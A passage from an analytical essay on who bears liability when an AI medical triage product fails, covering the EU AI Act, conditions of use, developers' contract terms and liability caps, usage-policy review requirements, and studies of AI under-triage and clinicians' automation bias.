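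The provider must then write instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* lists what they must contain, including the accuracy the provider found in testing, the circumstances that could reduce it, and the measures for human oversight. The instructions must also describe risks from foreseeable misuse and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. For the clinic's product, they should state how often it missed heart attacks in tests and whether it did worse with diabetic callers.

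The deployer has to follow these instructions. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system. If it has reason to think that the system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider and the regulator and stop using it. A deployer that can see that the conditions are not keeping the system safe therefore does not fully meet its duty by following them.

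A deployer that changes a system's purpose can take on the provider's duties as well. Suppose a clinic buys an AI receptionist for booking appointments and starts using it to triage emergencies. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the clinic replaces the original company as the provider of the system, which is now high-risk. Amendments made in July 2026 specify that the original company must still give the clinic technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But it owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk one. The clinic would then have all of a provider's duties with little of the knowledge needed to fulfil them. This gives clinics a strong reason not to repurpose the product, but it doesn't help patients if a clinic does so anyway.

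*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act in July, postponed these duties. The rules for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and emergency triage, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in products that already need outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Even then, the duties will help the patient only indirectly, through the product liability directive's presumption of a defect when a product breaches mandatory safety rules.

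A product's purpose is harder to identify when the product can do almost anything. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, makes this point about both general-purpose AI and AI agents. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* describes two ways to read the AI Act. Under the first, a provider that merely leaves a high-risk use possible has not intended it, so most of the responsibility moves to the deployer. Under the second, regulators might treat a usage policy that includes a high-risk use as an admission that the provider intended that use.

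The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are stricter than the first reading. If a provider presents its system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's purpose will include those uses, especially when they are feasible and foreseeable. A sentence in the terms of service is not enough to exclude a use that the provider's examples or marketing promote. DLA Piper (2026) describes this as effectively a presumption against broadly marketed products and thinks providers may find it hard to escape. The firm notes that many providers advertise their products for recruitment and public-sector decisions.

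The draft guidelines also address the advice to describe AI as an adjunct. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so it does not affect whether the system is high-risk. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. But the draft takes the right approach to a provider whose lawyers exclude a use that its sales staff are selling.

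The July amendments give more weight to the provider's own description of AI that forms part of a regulated product. Such AI can be high-risk if it performs a safety function, and under the recitals, whether it does depends on the provider's intended purpose. AI intended solely for convenience or "service efficiency" does not count as performing a safety function. A company that sells call-sorting software for use in a regulated product therefore has a reason to describe it as a way of shortening queues, even if it also determines which callers with chest pain have to wait. Since the definition of intended purpose includes sales materials, the company would have to describe the software the same way there too.

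### Conditions that no workplace can meet

The best argument for stated conditions is that each side knows what it must do before anyone gets hurt. A clinic that reads "keep a nurse on duty" can work out the cost of the nurse before it buys the product. If it dismisses her to save money, it should not be able to shift responsibility for the resulting harm to the developer that told it to keep her. The developer can test the product for one purpose instead of every purpose a customer might have.

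But the developer writes the conditions, and it can write them to protect itself. The clinic in the earlier example handles about 2,500 calls a month. If the manual requires a nurse to review every call, and each review takes four minutes, the reviews will take about 167 hours a month, which is roughly a full-time job. A clinic that bought the product to replace its nurse would need to hire her back, and the developer knows this. Few clinics will follow the condition, so it will give the developer a defence without making callers safer.

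Suppose the manual requires a nurse to take over only the calls about chest pain. Fifty calls at ten minutes each would take a little over eight hours a month. A clinic can do that if a nurse is available, and the condition addresses a danger the developer has identified. There is a good case for holding the clinic responsible if it ignores the condition. The developer still has to make sure the product recognises those calls, because the nurse relies on it to pass them to her.

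A court could therefore ask whether a competent clinic could follow the condition at the volume, price and staffing for which the maker sold the product. If not, the court should treat the condition as a disclaimer and give it little weight. "A clinician must verify all output" fails this test in most workplaces. It also assumes that the clinician has the means to verify the output, which the US Food and Drug Administration considers in its rules on decision-support software. A condition should count for more if it is specific and the maker has explained what can go wrong without it.

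### When marketing or known practice should override the terms

Marketing is the easier case, because Colorado's statute and the European draft guidelines both prevent a maker from disclaiming a use that it promotes. HeartWise's licence did not stop a claim based on its advertising. The same rule should apply to less obvious forms of promotion. If a developer's sales demonstration has no nurse in it, or the product arrives with the transfer to a nurse switched off, the developer has invited clinics to run it without one. The word "configured" in Colorado's statute is broad enough to cover such a setting.

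Known practice is harder, because a maker can learn that customers break its conditions without encouraging them to. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a worker injured his hand in a plastic-moulding machine after his employer cut a hole in its safety gate to suit production. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, even though there was evidence that it knew what its customer was doing. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a teenager lost his hand in a meat grinder after somebody removed the guard. The same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn people about the danger of using its machine without the guard. A jury dividing the blame between the two companies put 5% on the manufacturer and 95% on the grocery store that employed the teenager.

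A nurse's review is a safeguard for a triage product, as the guard was for the grinder. Hobart had sold the grinder decades before the accident and could not see what happened to the guard, but a company that hosts a triage product can often see whether anyone opens the transcripts. Suppose a transcript takes a minute to read, and the company's logs show that nurses at one clinic approve 98 of every 100 recommendations within five seconds. The company then knows that the nurses are approving nearly all the recommendations without reading the transcripts. It could, for example, hold back the advice until a nurse has opened the transcript, or suspend the service.

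There are good reasons not to let known practice completely override the stated conditions of use. Doctors often use approved drugs and devices for purposes the manufacturer never proposed, and their patients may benefit. Under a 2021 rule, the FDA does not treat a company as intending an unapproved use solely because the company knows that health care providers use its product that way. A rule that penalized makers for knowing how their products are used would also encourage them to stop checking, as Colorado's rule for component suppliers may do. Courts can reduce that problem by asking what a company should have noticed in records it already keeps, not only what someone there actually read.

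A maker that knows customers are ignoring an important condition should therefore have to take reasonable steps to restore the check or make the product safe without it. If it does nothing and keeps collecting fees, it should share responsibility for the harm, whatever its manual requires. But if the maker makes a nurse open every chest-pain transcript before the product can advise the caller, and the clinic gives the nurse's password to a receptionist, the clinic should be responsible for any harm that results.

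## The case for leaving the division to contracts

A contract needs the buyer's agreement, unlike conditions of use, which a maker can write alone. The companies in an AI supply chain could therefore agree on who pays when a product causes harm, and courts could enforce the agreement. English law already gives them considerable freedom to do this. Whittaker reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects contracts to be the main way of dividing liability within the chain and sees no special difficulty in applying contract law to AI. Shoosmiths' *New tech old law* advises these companies to treat negligence claims against each other as a fallback.

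### What companies can settle in advance

A court that divides responsibility after an accident has to work out what each company knew and could have done. The companies can divide it beforehand, when each can tell the other what it knows.

The parties can also put a price on the risk. On the figures used earlier, the product's mistakes cause an average of 40 cents of harm per call, or about €12,000 a year for a clinic that takes about 30,000 calls. Suppose the application developer charges the clinic €120,000 a year. It could offer to pay for every injury if the clinic pays about €12,000 more, plus a margin for the chance of one very large claim. If the developer can then halve the errors for €3,000, it will, because that saves it €6,000 in claims. But if the clinic can prevent the same errors more cheaply by keeping a nurse on call, it can turn down the offer, keep paying €120,000 and bear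 the risk itself.

The economist Ronald Coase made the general version of this argument in 1960. If bargaining costs little and everyone affected takes part, people tend to leave a risk with whoever can deal with it most cheaply, wherever the law first put it.

A contract can also set checks that suit the particular job. The clinic and the developer could agree that the product must transfer 99% of scripted chest-pain calls in a monthly test, that a nurse must pick up within 30 seconds, and that the developer must give two weeks' notice before it changes the underlying model. Either side can check whether the other is keeping these promises. A legislature that writes one law for hiring, lending and triage cannot be so specific or revise the law every year as models improve.

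Some buyers do negotiate like this. Pinsent Masons' *Supplier AI use ‘requires new approaches to liability and risk allocation’* describes how financial firms and their suppliers have long bargained hard over liability. It suggests that banks and insurers consider stronger protection where a supplier's use of AI changes the risk. Digital Diagnostics, which carries malpractice insurance for its eye-disease product, shows that a medical AI company can accept liability too.

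### What the standard terms offer

Most businesses accept a model developer's deployment contract without negotiating. The contract consists of the standard terms, a usage policy and any service agreement. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* took effect on 17 June 2025, according to *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, an entry in ConductAtlas' database of such documents. OpenAI's current services agreement took effect on 1 January 2026 (ConductAtlas, 2026).

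Anthropic supplies its models "as is" and does not promise accurate output. Customers must judge whether the output suits their purpose and where a human should review it, and they must warn their own users to check factual statements independently. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement gives customers slightly more, because OpenAI promises that its services will broadly match their documentation. But OpenAI does not promise accuracy either, and it makes the customer solely responsible for evaluating the output. If a model handles chest pain badly, the application developer will therefore struggle to show that the model developer broke any promise.

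Anthropic limits each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and excludes indirect losses such as lost profits. The cap applies even to claims for negligence and strict product liability. OpenAI also caps liability at 12 months' payments, and ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026) shows that the cap was still in the agreement in August. The May 2025 text of that agreement lifts the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Anthropic's terms have no such exception, though they apply the cap only as far as the law allows.

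A cap of this kind depends on the customer's bill, which may have little to do with how dangerous the product is. An application developer that spends €2,500 a month on a model gets a €30,000 cap whether its product writes restaurant menus or questions people about chest pain. The cap also applies to all claims combined, so if the product injures two patients in the same year, the €30,000 may have to cover both.

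**Indemnities.** OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all promise to cover certain legal claims against their customers, but these promises concern intellectual property. If a publisher sues a customer because a model's output copied a book, the model developer may have to pay. Google Cloud covers claims about both its training data and the output, and customers get this protection without having to renegotiate. According to the wording in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*, the cover applies only to services that are on a published list and that the customer pays for. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, withdraw the cover for output if the customer ignored safety features, changed the output or, as almost every application developer does, combined it with another company's products.

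Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic caps its copyright indemnity, so model developers will accept unlimited liability when enough customers want it. Nearly every business that publishes a model's output worries about copyright, but few customers of a general-purpose model could injure a patient. Shoosmiths observe that AI vendors are reluctant to cover claims arising from downstream use, other than intellectual property claims.

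The customer also indemnifies the AI company. Under Anthropic's terms, the customer must defend Anthropic against outsiders' claims about use that breaks the usage policy, and pay any resulting judgment. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement goes further. It requires the customer to cover claims related to any application it builds on OpenAI's models, even if the customer followed every rule. Neither company caps what the customer may owe under these indemnities.

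### The reviewer the contracts require

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, lists medical triage as a high-risk use. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" each recommendation before it reaches anyone who might rely on it. The reviewer must have the authority to change it and any licence the law requires for the work. The reviewer "remains responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness" of the result, and the customer must tell the patient that it used AI.

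The clinic's phone line has no such person, so it would break this policy if it ran on an Anthropic model. It would probably also break OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026). Since 20 November, these have banned automating high-stakes medical actions without human review. They have also banned tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Google relies more on prohibition. ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms* (2026) reports that in October Google extended its ban on high-risk activities to cover customers' use of AI agents. Google's terms have defined these activities as those where a failure could be expected to cause death or injury, which would include running a triage line.

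Anthropic's 2025 *Usage policy update* applied the review requirement only to output that consumers see, not to dealings between businesses. The new policy extends it to anyone who uses Anthropic's models for a listed purpose, including screening and ranking job applicants. An employer that rejects people on a model's recommendation now needs someone to review each rejection. But the policy exempts a model that applies a fixed rule without judging the individual. This gives application developers a reason to write a fixed rule that sends every caller with chest pain to the emergency services, which is also the change most likely to have saved the clinic's patient.

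OpenAI's terms are less consistent. Its service terms say its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, but they also contain rules for ChatGPT for Healthcare. Clinicians who use it must verify its information and may not rely primarily on its output for decisions about a patient.

Anthropic also describes the customer's responsibility in its constitution, the January 2026 document it uses to train its Claude models. Businesses that build on Claude, which the constitution calls "operators", must accept Anthropic's usage policies, and by doing so they take on responsibility for ensuring that Claude is used appropriately on their platforms. Anthropic wants Claude to treat an operator's instructions much like those of a fairly trusted employer, and to follow unexplained ones if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them. But operators can't remove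 certain protections, such as Claude pointing users to emergency services when someone's life is at risk.

The constitution gives the clinic's patient no contractual right to that protection. But Anthropic trains its models for emergency calls and mentions triage in its usage policy, so it would find it hard to argue that it could not foresee such calls. Since a model developer's duty of care depends largely on what it could foresee, a usage policy written to move responsibility to the customer could also help a patient sue the developer.

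### A €2 million injury

Suppose the clinic is in an EU country and owes a patient €2 million because the product told her to stay at home. The clinic's contract caps its claim against the application developer at a year's fees, which is €120,000. The application developer is a start-up that paid the model developer €30,000 over the same year, so its own claim against the model developer is capped at €30,000.

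If each company recovers as much as its contract allows, the application developer pays the clinic €120,000 and recovers €30,000 from the model developer. The clinic bears €1,880,000, or 94% of the damages, although it could not have repaired the model. The application developer bears €90,000 and the model developer €30,000.

Even this may be too optimistic for the clinic. Before the cap matters, the start-up has to show that the model developer broke a promise or a duty, despite all the disclaimers. The model developer may also argue that money paid for a patient's injury is an indirect loss, which the terms exclude altogether. In England the clinic could not easily avoid the cap by asking a court for contribution, because the 1978 Act lets companies expressly agree to limit contribution between themselves.

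The result changes if the patient can sue a maker directly. The table shows who ends up paying the €2 million if the new European product liability rules apply, the model itself was defective, and the clinic was not careless and owes the makers nothing.

| Company the patient sues | Clinic | Application developer | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, with both caps in force | €1,880,000 | €90,000 | €30,000 |
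| Application developer, with its €30,000 claim on the model developer | €0 | €1,970,000 | €30,000 |
| Model developer, with no indemnity | €0 | €0 | €2,000,000 |
| Model developer, with a full indemnity from the application developer | €0 | €2,000,000 | €0 |
| The same, but the application developer has only €500,000 | €0 | €500,000 | €1,500,000 |

The direct claim frees the clinic from the loss, and the patient no longer depends on the clinic's ability to pay. But the model developer bears the cost only if its contract with the start-up doesn't pass it on. Under a full indemnity, the patient can collect €2 million from the model developer, which can then recover it from the start-up. Product law is supposed to give the company that can fix a fault a reason to fix it, and the indemnity removes most of that reason unless the start-up runs out of money.

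It's unclear how much the real indemnities would cover. Anthropic's does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of the law, and the start-up could argue that supplying a defective component is such a violation. The European directive generally lets the companies decide between themselves who pays, and it allows a manufacturer to agree to give up its claim against a small software supplier. But Colorado's new statute voids some indemnities for discrimination claims.

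### Why the patient is not bound

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. The clinic's patient never accepted a cap, so neither the clinic nor a developer can use one against her. In English law, a 1999 Act means she could enforce a promise that the companies made for her benefit, unless they had agreed that outsiders could not. Their contract cannot take away her right to sue for negligence. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) also treats negligence as the route for a patient outside the chain of contracts.

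Courts once gave contracts much more power over the rights of people who were not party to them. In *Winterbottom v Wright* (1842), a mail-coach driver was injured when his coach broke down. Wright had promised the Postmaster General to keep the coach in repair, but the court held that the driver could not sue on a contract he had no part in. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords rejected that reasoning for manufacturers and held that a drinks maker could owe a duty of care to a woman who had no contract with it. If contracts alone decided who was responsible for AI triage, patients, like the driver, could not sue on a contract they had no part in.

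The companies' contract can still affect her case as evidence of which jobs each company took on, as the licence did in *Sampson v. HeartWise*.

A clinic might make the patient herself accept terms before the call. The European directive would defeat such terms in a product claim, and the English ban on excluding liability for negligent injury would defeat them in a negligence claim. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a hospital had made a patient sign away the right to sue for negligence as a condition of admission. California's Supreme Court refused to enforce the waiver, partly because someone who needs treatment is in no position to bargain.

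### What unfair-terms laws can strike down

The clinic did agree to its cap, so it needs a different argument. Under Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a supplier's standard terms can cap what a business customer recovers only if the cap is reasonable. Judges consider each side's bargaining strength, the supplier's resources and whether it could have insured the risk.

The Act's absolute ban on excluding liability for death or injury probably won't help the clinic. In *Thompson v T Lohan* (1987), a company hired out an excavator with a driver, who negligently killed a man. The man's widow recovered damages from the hire company, which used a contract term to pass the cost to its customer. The Court of Appeal enforced the term because the ban protects victims, and the widow already had her damages. A cap that affects only how two companies share a patient's damages would probably have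 to pass only the reasonableness test.

The cap in *St Albans v ICL*, the case about whether software counts as goods, failed that test. A mistake in ICL's software led a council to overestimate its population and set a local tax too low, and the contract limited ICL's liability to £100,000. The courts held the limit unreasonable, partly because ICL was a large company with £50 million of insurance. But in *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a software supplier's limits because two experienced businesses of similar strength had negotiated the contract. A start-up that clicks "accept" on a model developer's terms without negotiating them looks more like the council than like the buyer in *Watford*.

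The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 may not apply to Anthropic's liability cap, though ConductAtlas (2026) suggests that it might constrain the cap in the UK. Anthropic's British customers contract with its Irish company under Irish law and must take disputes to an arbitrator in Dublin. The Act doesn't normally apply to a contract governed by foreign law unless that law was chosen mainly to avoid the Act, and an Irish company has an ordinary reason to choose Irish law. Irish legislation gives businesses that buy services much weaker protection than the Act does.

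Customers in the United States contract with Anthropic under California law. California does not let companies contract out of liability for fraud or wilful injury, and in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) its Supreme Court held that this rule also bars caps on damages for wilful injury. Courts will usually enforce a cap on damages for ordinary negligence between two businesses. It is less certain that they would enforce one for gross negligence, which is central to Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike over a faulty software update.

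### Buyers with and without bargaining power

The US government gets better terms than the clinic would. In April 2026 the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, approved a version of OpenAI's services agreement that removes both the customer's duty to indemnify OpenAI and the cap on OpenAI's liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. OpenAI also gives up its right to suspend the whole service merely because the customer broke a usage policy. Federal law forced some of these changes, since agencies generally may not promise open-ended indemnities. Even so, OpenAI was willing to sell without a cap on liability for negligent injury when a buyer insisted on removing it.

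Trowers & Hamlins warned in January 2026 that smaller firms may lack the power to negotiate their own terms, and that the risks of triage chatbots and similar products ultimately rest with the organisation using them. According to Pinsent Masons, the British government acknowledged in 2024 that businesses using AI may be liable for risks that arise further up the chain and that they cannot fully understand. Whittaker also distinguishes companies' legal freedom to divide risk from how negotiations work in practice. *Risky Business*, a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, examines those negotiations.

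The application developer can be in an even worse position than the clinic. A large hospital group may demand that it accept a high liability cap, while the model developer offers it only the standard one. A&O Shearman calls application developers the "squeezed middle" because they may be liable to people downstream and unable to pass the cost upstream. A start-up with few assets may sign anyway because it has little to lose by promising more than it can pay, but the clinic would then be unable to recover the full amount. Farrer & Co's *Liability for AI in the supply chain* treats a supplier's ability to pay as something for the buyer to consider. Even an insured supplier may have a policy that excludes AI.

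OpenAI and Anthropic both cap their liability at 12 months' fees, so the start-up would gain little by switching between them, though competition could in principle produce better offers. They have a reasonable argument for a cap, since a company that charges €30,000 a year can't accept unlimited liability for every use a customer might think of without raising its prices or refusing medical customers. That argument justifies a limit for uses the developer doesn't know about, but it's much weaker for a triage product the developer has discussed with its customer, because the developer can then estimate the risk and charge for it.

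Small buyers could offset some of their weakness by acting together. WiredGov reported in May that participants in a workshop held by techUK, a British trade body for technology companies, favoured certification of individual products and basic supplier checks that organisations of any size could carry out. A shared contract for clinics could similarly address liability by requiring every triage supplier to carry, say, €5 million of insurance for patient injuries. That would protect the clinic in the example far better than the right to sue a start-up for €120,000.

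The patient is still not a party to the contract. If clinics and developers find it cheaper to tolerate a few missed heart attacks than to employ nurses, both can gain from agreeing to do so, provided that patients rarely sue or cannot prove their claims. Coase's argument works only if the companies have to count the patients' losses as their own, as negligence and product liability law requires. Contracts can divide that liability between the companies, but they cannot replace the legal duty to patients that it rests on.

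### Review clauses that the supplier does not check

The required human reviewer is the part of these contracts most likely to protect patients, but only if customers actually provide one, and model developers have limited ways to check. Anthropic says that its Safeguards Team monitors use of its models, and it may ask customers for information or suspend their access. But a developer that sees a question about chest pain and the model's answer may have no record of whether a nurse read the answer before the patient heard it.

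The history at the end of OpenAI's usage policies shows that until October 2022, developers had to wait for the company's approval before launching a product. In November 2022, OpenAI stopped requiring them to register their applications and began relying on automated and manual monitoring instead. Approving every small application would have been very slow, and monitoring can catch a product that changes after approval. But monitoring detects forbidden content more easily than the absence of a nurse, because only the content appears in the text.

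A clause may even benefit the model developer when nobody checks compliance. Suppose the start-up promises the model developer that a qualified person will review every recommendation, then sells the clinic a line with no clinician. The clinic may never have read that promise, and the model developer collects its fees as long as nothing goes wrong. If a patient sues the model developer, the missing review puts the start-up in breach of the usage policy. Under terms like Anthropic's, the start-up must then pay for the model developer's defence and any judgment, so the clause shifts the cost of the injury without making anyone safer.

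The model developer should be able to rely on a review clause only if it took reasonable steps to make sure customers follow it. Before granting access for a triage product, it could ask who will review the calls. It could also require the application developer to record each approval, and it could inspect a sample of those records. These checks would cost money, but Anthropic and OpenAI already vet some customers. Anthropic runs application programmes for people who want fewer restrictions on cybersecurity and life-science work. OpenAI requires prior approval for national security uses and for businesses that give others direct access to its models. Neither company's standard policy requires approval before a customer starts a medical triage line.

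## Triage: whether the remaining clinician can catch the model's errors

The review that Anthropic's usage policy requires protects a patient only if the reviewer notices when the product is wrong. The case for leaving the duty of care with clinicians and hospitals also depends on the reviewer noticing these errors. If a nurse weighs each recommendation and overrules the bad ones, she is doing a version of her old job and her employer can fairly answer for it as before, but if she approves nearly everything, including the mistakes, she is only signing off the product's decisions.

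Suppose the clinic rehires its nurse to approve every recommendation before the caller hears it. How well she protects callers depends on how often the product underrates an urgent call and how many of those mistakes she catches. Researchers have measured both, but rarely together or with real patients.

### How often AI products under-rate emergencies

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that can suggest how soon a user should see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms. Three physicians used clinical guidelines to set the correct urgency for each case. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies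 (52%), the product advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

Those 64 responses cover only severe asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 mistakes. In a separate test of strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and torn aortas, the product under-rated the urgency in none of its 128 responses. It did worse when the danger depended on how the illness was likely to develop. In one asthma case it identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of failing breathing, then discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. A nurse skimming that answer would see the right warning sign followed by a plausible reason to ignore it.

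OpenAI objected that people use ChatGPT Health in conversations with follow-up questions, according to Medical Economics. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of format by giving the same 60 cases to six general-purpose models, though not to ChatGPT Health itself. On the four emergency cases, the models underrated the urgency in 17% of responses when they had to choose a lettered option under the original instructions. When they answered a patient-style message, they underrated it in 21% of responses if they had to reply with a single letter and in 50% if they replied in their own words. All the free-text mistakes were recommendations to see a doctor the same day, which the scoring counted as too slow.

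The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often such products miss emergencies in general. But the format does not excuse every mistake, because a patient who is struggling to breathe may need treatment before the afternoon.

Results also differ between products. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (November 2026) compared models on questions about breathing problems, scoring 50 high-risk responses from each against urgency levels fixed in advance. ChatGPT-5.5 under-rated the urgency in 8% of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five emergency cases to hospital, while the NHS's online symptom checker missed one, a sudden form of glaucoma. Five cases are too few to rank the products. The NHS checker's mistake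 would have led to a call with a nurse, who could have corrected it.

Some mistakes also recur whenever the same case is entered. In *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*, testers entered cases based on past triage failures into a symptom checker. It rated the urgency too low in 25 of 390 trials, all from four cases. Two of these involved children with excessive thirst or urination, which can be signs of diabetes, and the checker rated their urgency too low every time. Until the maker corrects such a fault, every reviewing nurse has to catch it separately.

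There is much less evidence from real patients. For *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026) searched for prospective studies published up to November 2025 and found four that qualified. All four tested rule-based tools rather than machine learning or generative AI. Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2%, but the studies defined it differently and none systematically measured harm to patients. The highest figure came from a Finnish study that compared a tool with nurses' assessments. The researchers reviewed 21 critical cases and found that none had compromised a patient's safety.

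OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians compared answers from GPT-5.5 Instant with answers that other physicians had written with internet access and no time limit. They found that the model missed fewer warning signs and fewer necessary referrals. OpenAI was testing its own product, and it tested written answers rather than live calls. But if the result holds for triage, a nurse who reviews the product will often be checking something better than she is at spotting danger. Her review then helps only if she catches mistakes she would not make herself.

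### Whether clinicians notice a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's suggestions. It may lead a clinician to follow wrong advice, or to fail to act because the system did not prompt her. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of this bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, that tested whether doctors catch a model's errors. The 44 doctors, who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73.3%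 on average, against 84.9% for the others, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases instead of 90.5%. Since only half their cases had planted errors, the drop on those cases was probably about twice as large as the averages suggest. They had more than 12 minutes a case, so lack of time does not fully explain the result.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from a model's errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, the least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced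 46%.

A pathology experiment looks more reassuring. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), specialists abandoned a correct judgment for a wrong AI suggestion in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. But the 560 include assessments where the AI was right, so 7% is not the share of wrong suggestions they accepted. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

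Many rules assume that clinicians will resist bad advice if they can see what it is based on. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested a similar assumption in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them an AI answer with its cited sources. The physicians judged whether each source supported the answer and could then change their own. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

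When a physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign which answers had convincing sources. Still, the physicians had examined the sources behind the advice, as a careful reviewer should, and misleading sources seem to have persuaded many of them.

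Review catches some kinds of error well. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in health care, reports that clinicians' checks cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But omissions are harder to spot, because the reviewer has to notice something that is not on the page. This is a serious problem for triage, because if the product never asks a caller with chest discomfort whether she has diabetes, the transcript will still read as complete and reassuring.

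### Whether the skill survives

A reviewer also has to stay good at the job. A 2025 study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, suggests that using AI may erode that skill. The study covered 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, some before their centres introduced it and some after. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that the share of examinations in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

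The researchers told The Hospitalist that the drop was unexpectedly larger at centres that started with higher detection rates. They took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected, but unusually high rates also tend to fall back by chance. The study was observational, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors might have affected the findings. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a different study, calls that study's results a reassuring sign that doctors learn from AI-assisted colonoscopy.

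The evidence on skill loss is therefore mixed, but the danger may be greater in triage. The Polish doctors still performed colonoscopies themselves, whereas a nurse who only approves transcripts no longer questions callers, and one who joins the clinic after the change may never have learned how.

### When people and AI do better together

A large Swedish trial shows that people and AI can work well together. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. The AI scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read most of the images, and two read those with the highest scores. This method detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read every image without AI, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that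 appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown 44% fewer readings with AI.

This is consistent with the experiments on automation bias, which measured what clinicians do when the AI is wrong. The Swedish trial measured the overall result when the AI was mostly right. Radiologists in the trial may well have accepted some wrong scores and still found more cancers in total.

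The Swedish radiologists looked at the mammogram itself, so they could find a tumour that the AI had missed, whereas the clinic's nurse would see only the answers to questions that the product chose. A radiologist also stayed on every case in Sweden, while the AI directed extra attention to the riskiest women. The researchers followed the women long enough to count the cancers that screening had missed, but few clinics would learn what happened to every caller who stayed at home.

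A trial of a chatbot that interviewed patients before they saw a specialist fits this explanation. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that notes by doctors who had the chatbot's output could not be reliably distinguished from notes by doctors who did not. The doctors apparently did not copy its assessments, and they still met each patient. The comparison did not measure how they would respond to a wrong assessment. By contrast, people defer more when an output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

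Doctors often add little when they work from the same written case as the AI. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored a median of 76% with a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors diagnosed more accurately with AI, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own view, but *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that doctors using AI still did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Written cases favour the AI because somebody has already examined the patient and recorded the relevant facts. A nurse who reads only a transcript is in much the same position as the doctors in these trials, but one who can ring the caller back can check the facts directly, more like a radiologist looking at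 the mammogram.

### The American rule on independent review

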